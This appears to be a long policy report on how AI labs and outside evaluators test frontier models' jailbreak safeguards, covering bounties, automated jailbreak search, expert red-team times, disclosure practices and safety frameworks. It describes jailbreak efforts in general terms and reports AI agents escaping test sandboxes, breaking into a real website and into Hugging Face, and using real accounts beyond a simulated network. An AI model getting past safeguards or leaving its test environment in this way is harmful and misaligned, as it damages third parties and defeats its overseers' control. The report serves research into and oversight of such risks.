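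In February 2026, a month after Anthropic published these results, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, using only the replies that any user can see. CNAS says the technique started a new era in which jailbreaks are easier to find. The participants in Anthropic's bounty had spent their 1,700 hours on the methods they knew at the time.

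### Prizes as a measure of difficulty

From April to July 2026, OpenAI ran a bounty for jailbreaks of GPT-5.5's safeguards against biological misuse. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reports that the main prize was $25,000 for the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's test questions. The prompt had to work in a new chat without triggering moderation. Researchers had to apply, and only GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app was in scope.

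These conditions exclude some attacks that would still be useful to a criminal. Someone who needs a different prompt for each question, or who gets all five answers but triggers moderation, can't win the main prize. OpenAI offered smaller awards for partial results, which gives participants a reason to report such attacks.

An unclaimed prize gives a rough idea of how hard a jailbreak is to find. If many capable people know about a $25,000 prize and nobody wins it, finding a jailbreak probably takes more work than they think the money is worth. The evidence is much weaker if only a few capable people apply. A bounty's results are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people took part, how experienced they were and how long they spent. This includes the bounty that Anthropic opened after Claude Fable 5 returned to public use.

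### Automated search

Programs can try far more attacks than people can. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks. A single Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, would need about 80 years to do that search.

OpenAI then tested its best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which the model may use tools hundreds of times, to see whether the jailbreak worked across different tasks and whether it made the model worse at them. An attack that gets past the safeguards but confuses the model is of little use to a criminal. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack barely reduced the model's abilities.

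With blocking switched on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks early in testing and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The second result covers only one known attack, which OpenAI had just worked to block, so it doesn't show how well the new safeguards would stop attacks the search had missed.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran known jailbreaks, tried variations on them and searched for new ones. The known jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write working exploits. But OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and added protections against them. The company reports using about 200,000 GPU hours for one part of this work.

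The two figures don't show that OpenAI searched less thoroughly for Astra. The 200,000 hours are a partial count, and they cover only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the programs attacking it. The attackers had also become more efficient. One of them, GPT-Red, is a model OpenAI trained to discover new attacks by having it practise against other models. A better attacker might find in 1,000 hours what an older one would miss in 10,000, so GPU hours measure how much computing a lab used but not how thorough the search was.

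OpenAI combines these searches with human red-teaming. Four private organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI says it fixed everything they found before launch. Four private organisations also tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A qualifying jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies are meant to block and leave the model able to carry out the task. The testers could therefore have bypassed some safeguards without finding a qualifying jailbreak.

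Stricter safeguards also blocked more harmless requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested both models on requests it had marked as either harmful or benign. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also blocked 4.7% of the benign ones, up from 1%.

### How long the UK institute's experts need

AISI's red team attacks models from most of the leading labs and records how long it takes to break them. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a 2026 session in which four experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used their own program to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them the instructions. AISI's times therefore measure how long experts with specialised software take to break a model, not how long people typing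 into a chat window would take.

In its published comparisons, AISI measures how long its experts take to develop a universal jailbreak that elicits forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would give it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. Later times come from other accounts of AISI's work, including The Decoder's report on GPT-5.5, Anthropic's model card for Claude Fable 5 (as cited by CNAS), and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6.

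| System | Expert time | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system | 10 minutes | A publicly known attack that worked for biological misuse |
| Unnamed system, released six months later | Over 7 hours | A new universal jailbreak for biological misuse |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 6 hours | A universal jailbreak for all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had flagged |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Hours, then days | A jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, extended to longer agent tasks within days |
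| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Often within hours | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some of which worked in long agent tasks |

GPT-5.6 is the most recent model with a published time. OpenAI's account of jailbreak testing for GPT-6 Astra covers the company's own searches and testing by the four private organisations, but gives no time from AISI.

The table doesn't show that safeguards stopped improving after 2025. The seven hours were for biological misuse, while the times for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were for cyberattacks, which are harder to defend against because many harmless requests look similar. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Six hours for cyber requests would be a large improvement on those ten minutes,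 but AISI has not published times for the same subject across all these models.

Davies also found large differences between labs, with some of the latest models taking about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. AISI attributes most of this gap to how much work companies put into their safeguards, not to how capable their models are. In a public contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. A company can also focus its safeguards on one subject, which may be why a model does well in its system card while people on social media quickly get it to produce other harmful content.

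Davies calls the time to a jailbreak "a pretty rough metric", partly because it depends on what the team already knows. The team broke one system in ten minutes using an attack it already had, but had to develop a new attack for the later system. The team also improves its methods whenever labs improve their defences, so if AISI needs six hours in two successive years, the safeguards have probably become stronger.

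FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,500 attacks, while AISI found them in every round of testing, often within hours. These results can both be true, because the model can be well protected against known techniques and still be vulnerable to experts with inside information. FAR.AI combined publicly documented techniques, whereas AISI's experts could change their attacks as they learned. AISI could also read the reasoning of the AI monitor that checks for harmful content, see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and find out immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Timing may also explain some of the difference, since OpenAI worked to block the particular jailbreaks AISI had reported before it launched the model, and FAR.AI published its results three weeks after the launch.

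### What "no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours" supports

Suppose a lab announces that outside testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's cyber safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. If every hour has the same small chance of success, the rule of three applies to hours as well as attempts. With 95% confidence, the chance of success is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%, per hour, so similar testers would need at least 1,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. The result doesn't show that no such jailbreak exists, or even that finding one would take 3,000 hours.

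The calculation counts all hours equally, although they are not interchangeable. Split evenly among the 405 people invited to Anthropic's first bounty, 3,000 hours would be about seven hours each. If finding a jailbreak takes one person 40 hours, mostly spent learning how the safeguards react, none of the 405 would find it in that time, but anyone working full-time for a week would. Ten people working 300 hours each would be much more likely to find such a jailbreak in the same total time.

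The testers' skill makes a similar difference. Suppose only 5% of the hours came from testers as skilled as AISI's red team, or 150 hours in total. If they found nothing, the rule of three implies that such experts need at least 50 hours on average to break the safeguards, rather than 1,000. AISI took six hours to break GPT-5.5. If that is typical, experts at this level would almost certainly break similar safeguards within 150 hours. A lab whose testers found nothing therefore either has much stronger safeguards than GPT-5.5 had or hired very few testers this skilled, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing who the testers were.

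Testers also need a reason to keep going. Someone who sees a 10% chance of winning $15,000 for 100 hours of work can expect to earn an average of $15 an hour. Many security professionals can earn more elsewhere and might give up early. A criminal group that hopes to make millions by breaking into the companies that run the file-transfer program has much more reason to continue.

A test that finds nothing is more convincing when the testers had more access. In 2025, for example, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and turned off some protections so that AISI could test parts of the system separately. If experts find nothing under these conditions, an outsider with the same skills would probably find nothing in the same time. If AISI does find a jailbreak in six hours, an outsider could take much longer, and the lab might ban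 the outsider's account first. But once the model is public, 1,000 people who each try for three hours will together spend as many hours as the lab's entire test.

The lab's claim also depends on what it counts as success. Suppose the testers had ten target requests, including the file-transfer request, and a universal jailbreak had to work on all ten. A tester who got the file-transfer exploit and four other answers would not have found a universal jailbreak, so the lab's announcement would still be true. With FAR.AI's cut-off of more than three quarters, eight answers would be enough, and the testers might have found a universal jailbreak in the same 3,000 hours. Finding nothing is also stronger evidence if an answer needs only half the detail of an unguarded model's to count, because success is then easier for the testers.

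Anthropic's reason for concentrating on universal jailbreaks is also less convincing for this example. Someone building a biological weapon needs help with many steps, but a thief who already knows how to break into a network may need only one exploit. OpenAI takes this into account in its plans for Astra, giving priority to attacks that work on many requests but also tracking narrower ones that would help with an important step towards severe harm.

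The 3,000 hours apply to one version of the safeguards. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, and AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, AISI expects more testing to reveal jailbreaks similar to those it had already reported.

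## Who tests before release, and on what terms

Before a release, labs rely on their own staff, paid contractors, invited experts, non-profit evaluators and government bodies to test their models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), for example, OpenAI lists the US and UK government institutes and three independent organisations among its outside testers. These groups differ in the skill and access that make a test result convincing. The lab usually decides who takes part and has a large say in the terms.

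### Staff, contractors and invited experts

A lab's own safeguards team has the best access. Its members know how the safeguards work and can test every version up to the day of release. But the lab pays them and decides what to publish. For example, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document, and it leaves out details that could help attackers, but also proprietary information and preliminary analyses.

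Paid outsiders work under similar limits. According to a summary of OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) by the marketing agency Stan Ventures, OpenAI gives assessors early versions of a model and pays them in money or subsidised computing, regardless of what they find. The assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews their drafts to keep out proprietary or dangerous information, but not to influence their conclusions.

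Testing an early version gives the lab time to fix the problems testers find, but the results may not apply to the model the public receives. For example, OpenAI adjusted GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals after the first tests.

Outside testers also need the lab's permission to switch safeguards off, and OpenAI is reconsidering how it gives that permission. In July 2026 the security company Irregular told OpenAI that models had reached the internet from a test environment that Irregular had meant to isolate. One model broke into a real website because the site had the same address as the fictional target. Days later, AISI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had used real accounts and services outside the simulated network during a test with the cyber classifiers off. OpenAI (2026) then announced a review of how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards.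 The company wants to preserve rigorous independent testing, but stricter terms could make it harder for outsiders to test each safeguard separately.

Experts who join a bug bounty are paid only if they succeed, and they generally attack the system as a user would, without access to its internals. They also give up control over their findings. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes the terms of two bounties on weapons-related jailbreaks. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications. Anthropic forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has already fixed.

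### Non-profit evaluators

METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, takes no payment for its evaluations, although labs give it free access to their models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report.

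Unfavourable findings do get published under such terms. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. It criticised the company's use of a staff survey, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

Evaluators who refuse payment still depend on labs for access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits, and that the researchers received more complete transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The researchers stood by their findings and said the edits had removed nothing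 else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that worry about discouraging labs from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected their judgement in drafting and redacting the report.

Lack of time also limited the team's work. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it considered far less reliable than human researchers.

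METR mostly studies what models might do on their own initiative. Less is public about the terms on which non-profits test for jailbreaks. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release. Gleave, who runs it, writes that labs listen but dispute how severe its findings are and decide for themselves when to fix the problems. SecureBio, which also tests for OpenAI, does narrower reviews for Anthropic and needs the company's permission to publish the results. If a lab can withhold permission, the published results may look better than the full set.

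### Government institutes

AISI is a UK government body, so its budget doesn't come from labs, but it does depend on them for access, which has sometimes been extensive. OpenAI gave the institute non-public versions of its models in 2025 and met weekly with its testers, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. AISI submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded with engineering changes, retraining and stricter policy enforcement.

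Even with this access, AISI could not verify the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. Its publications can also leave out details that customers would want. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, compares the jailbreak times of two systems without naming them.

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, so some results may never become public.

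Labs frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or no safeguards for capability tests like AISI's Zero Energy runs. CAISI also tests safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users, before and after its release. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and reported them to OpenAI, which fixed them within one business day.

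CAISI is independent of the labs but exposed to political pressure. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that the centre has no permanent legal basis. It also reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job after four days amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic.

### The executive order of June 2026

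On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave US security agencies a formal role in reviewing models before release. He told officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also works on cyber defence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

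The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for labs. A lab could ask whether its model was covered, then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The lab and the government would choose those partners together.

The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted only 14.

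The order doesn't mention jailbreaks or the safeguards meant to stop them. A lab could therefore take part in the whole review without anyone testing whether its public model would write the file-transfer exploit for an ordinary user. The order also doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

Officials nevertheless criticised Anthropic for releasing Claude Fable 5 too soon. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that the company had not waited for a government clearinghouse that could have signed off on the release. But the only clearinghouse in the order coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and has no power to approve a model. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) notes that the framework for reviewing models was not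 due until 1 August.

In July, the White House was negotiating a voluntary testing standard with five labs. On 3 August, an official said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration still had not published it on 10 September. At that point, outsiders could not tell whether the labs had agreed to any jailbreak test, let alone a pass mark.

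### Evaluators inside the labs

After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, the labs promised outside evaluators much closer access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that labs embed independent evaluators and let them publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary and doesn't specify how the reviews should work. Illinois law, by contrast, will require audits from 2028.

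The promises were hard to put into practice because the labs worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. Reuters cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that, on 5 October, both labs were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said it redacts only confidential information. Such redactions can still be a serious restriction, because details of how a safeguard works may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of whether it is adequate.

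Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

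METR's arrangement is closer to the original proposal. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. They can publish without prior approval, with limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that METR is the only evaluator in the top of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can also publish without approval, while those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need permission to publish.

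OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four organisations to carry out narrower projects. thezvi quotes the terms in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The terms for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, are among the most fully described, and they differ from METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
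|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves staff in advance; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else |
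| Publication | No prior approval; Anthropic can request redactions in a few defined categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but can't tell readers what the unconfirmed information was.

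Critics considered this far short of Altman's promise. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, also criticised the company's control over whom assessors can meet.

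Staff may be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators even when the rules allow it. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe it was over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

OpenAI links the November agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo is examining whether models might covertly work against their developers, and METR is looking for misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models and helping OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour. None of the four projects mainly tests whether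 users can jailbreak OpenAI's public models. A follow-up by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

### Reporting a jailbreak from outside

Invited testers at least know where to send their findings. Suppose an independent researcher discovers a jailbreak that makes a released model write the file-transfer exploit. She needs to tell the people who can fix it without revealing the method to criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that most labs give her no good way to do this.

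Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. A Google user can mark a reply as unsafe, but can't describe the method that produced it or find out whether anyone acted on the report. SpaceXAI accepts reports by e-mail. Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

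OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks, but a researcher has to be accepted and sign an NDA to take part. The lab then grades her report by criteria she can't see. If the same jailbreak works on another company's model, it is unclear whether she may warn that company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that because labs like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks, they have an incentive to understate severity.

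They also suggest that labs may ignore reports for fear of lawsuits, since a written record could help someone prove negligence. As evidence that liability worries the labs, they cite OpenAI's support, later withdrawn, for a bill limiting liability for mass harm. The support shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any lab left a report unanswered because of it.

Labs' current practices partly address these concerns. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model, with no NDA required. The researcher with the file-transfer jailbreak could report it there, tell other affected companies, and publish her findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, but she would not be paid. Labs have also agreed to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, which one company could use to warn another. Google argues that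 a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave respond that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples.

They attribute the openness of Anthropic's cyber programme to government pressure, on the grounds that its programme for weapons-related jailbreaks remains closed. The difference may also have a practical reason, since companies can patch vulnerable software after an exploit becomes public, but there is no similar fix once instructions for a biological weapon are published.

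Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs for full prompts and harmful replies, but let researchers warn governments and other affected labs. Researchers could also describe their work in general terms once the lab has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want labs to publish their grading criteria and, ideally, allow appeals to an independent expert.

In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the reporting and repair of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected lab at once and publish statistics on how long repairs take. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's process, but labs still choose whether to respond.

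CNAS would give much of this work to CAISI and the NSA, which would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and authorise any public disclosure. Labs might answer government agencies faster than they would a private body. But some researchers might hesitate to report jailbreaks to a government that had just responded to one by barring all foreign nationals from a model.

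Under either system, someone would have to decide when a jailbreak is safe to publish. Software companies can often close a flaw with a single update, but a lab may block one jailbreak and remain vulnerable to variations on it. Even a general description of the blocked jailbreak could then help an attacker find a variation that still works, so the wait before publication might need to be longer than the few months usual for software.

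## How the labs define sufficient safeguards

A jailbreak test can delay a release only if the lab has some idea of what result would be unacceptable. Labs at least outline this in their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features the published frameworks share, such as commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before the lab can protect against it. The frameworks differ more in how they describe adequate protection. The standard can be a numerical limit on harmful answers, a comparison with earlier safeguards, or a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

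### When safeguards become necessary

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can carry out attacks from start to finish on reasonably well-defended targets, or if it can automate the discovery and exploitation of security flaws that matter in practice. A model that could reliably fulfil the file-transfer request without human guidance would probably meet the second condition.

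OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards against misuse before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also needs sufficient safeguards during development.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the second if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind. The other two concern AI systems that might sabotage their developers' work and systems that automate research.

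None of the four covers cyberattacks, although the dispute over Claude Fable 5 was about help with hacking. The policy therefore sets no standard for safeguards against the file-transfer request. Anthropic limits the policy to the catastrophic risks it considers most important and deals with other risks elsewhere, for example in its usage policy.

Both companies compare a model's abilities with those of older technology. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline for its new weapons threshold. A model can therefore cross a threshold even if several competitors already offer the same help. A severity scale instead compares a jailbreak with what attackers can obtain today, so a model could need strict safeguards even when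 a jailbreak of it receives the lowest rating.

### The pass marks side by side

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have also published frameworks. For these five labs, the table describes the 2025 versions, which may have changed since. Labs revise these documents often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

| Lab and version | What triggers safeguards | What counts as sufficient | Who decides, and what follows a failure |
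|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons | Classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, plus other protections | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide; a delay is compulsory only in certain scenarios involving competitors |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High or Critical capability | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The chief executive or a delegate decides; no release at High without sufficient safeguards, and no further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified a standard |
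| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | A "critical capability level" | An adequate safety case | An internal governance body decides; the lab may put release or development on hold |
| Meta, version 1.1 (February 2025) | High or critical risk of enabling a catastrophe | Mitigations that reduce the risk to a moderate level | Senior leaders decide; no release at high risk, and development stops at critical risk |
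| Microsoft (February 2025) | High or critical capability | Remaining risk no higher than medium | Executive officers or their delegates decide; Microsoft pauses if it can't reduce the risk enough |
| Amazon (February 2025) | A "critical capability threshold" | Appropriate safeguards | Amazon does not release the model without them |
| xAI (August 2025) | Restricted queries, for example about biological weapons | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | A model above the ceiling does not meet xAI's condition for release |

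Of these seven documents, only xAI's contains a number for how often the model may give forbidden help.

### A numerical ceiling

A 5% ceiling has the advantage that anyone with the same queries and grader could repeat the test, and a lab whose model answered 7% of the queries could not claim to have passed.

But the tester still has a lot of freedom. Suppose a lab sends 1,000 restricted queries and the model answers 40. The measured rate of 4% is below the ceiling, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.8% to 5.2%, so the true rate could be above the ceiling. If the grader missed a quarter of the harmful answers, the model actually answered about 53 queries and failed the test.

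The choice of attacks matters even more. In the 2025 comparison of ten commercial models, one type of disguise more than doubled the success rate of weapons questions. A lab that sends its restricted queries without disguises measures whether the model recognises an obvious request, which is useful but does not test jailbreak resistance.

An average can also hide a universal jailbreak. Suppose a tester tries 50 techniques on every query, and one always works while the others never do. The model answers only 2% of the attempts and passes easily, but anyone who knows the working technique can get an answer to every query. A ceiling on the average rate would therefore need a second test alongside it, such as FAR.AI's search for techniques that work across a whole domain.

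OpenAI's staff have to choose a way to measure how well each safeguard they select works, and an "efficacy threshold" for it to meet. OpenAI's framework doesn't list these numerical thresholds, and the company can set different ones for different releases. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a jailbreak test, but readers can't look up what rate OpenAI required.

### Comparison with earlier safeguards

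For its first weapons threshold, Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", along with access controls, red-teaming, bounties and threat intelligence. Classifiers can be compared with earlier ones even when nobody knows how to measure the absolute risk, and the promise commits Anthropic to maintaining a level of protection it has already reached.

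However, the policy doesn't define robustness. Anthropic's 2025 study tested strict classifiers against human attackers and more permissive ones against automated attacks, so a new classifier might be as robust as one set but not the other.

Attackers' tools also improve, and the policy doesn't specify whether to compare a new classifier with how robust the old ones were at the time or how robust they would be today. Suppose Anthropic's first classifiers would have held off a skilled attacker for 100 hours in 2025, but would hold off the same attacker with today's tools for only 10. To count as equally robust, a new classifier would have to last 100 hours today under the first reading but only 10 under the second. The automated technique that AISI announced in February 2026 makes this a practical problem.

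Equally robust classifiers can leave more risk when the model behind them is more capable, because a response that gets past them may help an attacker more. For its second weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to cover a wider range of uses with protections at least as strong as those for the first. It recommends a higher standard for the industry as a whole, under which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. It doesn't commit to meeting these industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

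Anthropic has also used a comparison to judge its testing. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated red-teaming system and compared the results with those of bounties on its biological classifiers between April and September. The comparison alone can't show whether the automated system is now very good or the bounties attracted few skilled people.

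### A judgement about the remaining risk

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" risk, and people judge whether they do. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, receives one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The safeguards report must describe the possible routes to severe harm, how well the safeguards work against each, and what risk remains. The group can then recommend release or ask for more testing. If it finds the safeguards insufficient, it can propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

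The group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision, and a board committee oversees the process.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects board members. Anthropic publishes its full assessments as Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must also publish an analysis of that model's risks.

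*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the general direction of the misuse safeguards in version 2 of the framework but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Two groups of careful reviewers could read the same evidence and disagree about whether a risk is sufficiently small, and the framework gives them no way to settle the disagreement.

The labs have reasons for avoiding fixed rules. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, an approach that version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* calls "flawed". A model that refuses the test questions gets a low score, but an attacker with a jailbreak may get far more out of it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a named set of protections, the ASL-3 safeguards, before a model above certain thresholds could be released. Anthropic now considers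 specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to define the kind of argument a developer should be able to make.

Fixed rules make it easier to notice when a lab breaks them. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that it once completed a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The company could identify this small lapse because the rule set an exact time limit. It later extended the interval to six months. A requirement to make a "strong argument" offers no similar check, because the people who make the argument will usually think it is strong.

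OpenAI has to rely even more on judgement at its Critical level, because Version 2 of its framework gives examples of safeguards for the High level but none for Critical. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified a Critical standard, though OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches that level. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August, when Astra was already close to the threshold.

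OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, describes work on stronger monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. According to Constantin, the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. Two weeks later OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, so it had been working out what Critical safeguards should be while building a model that needed them.

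### Safety cases

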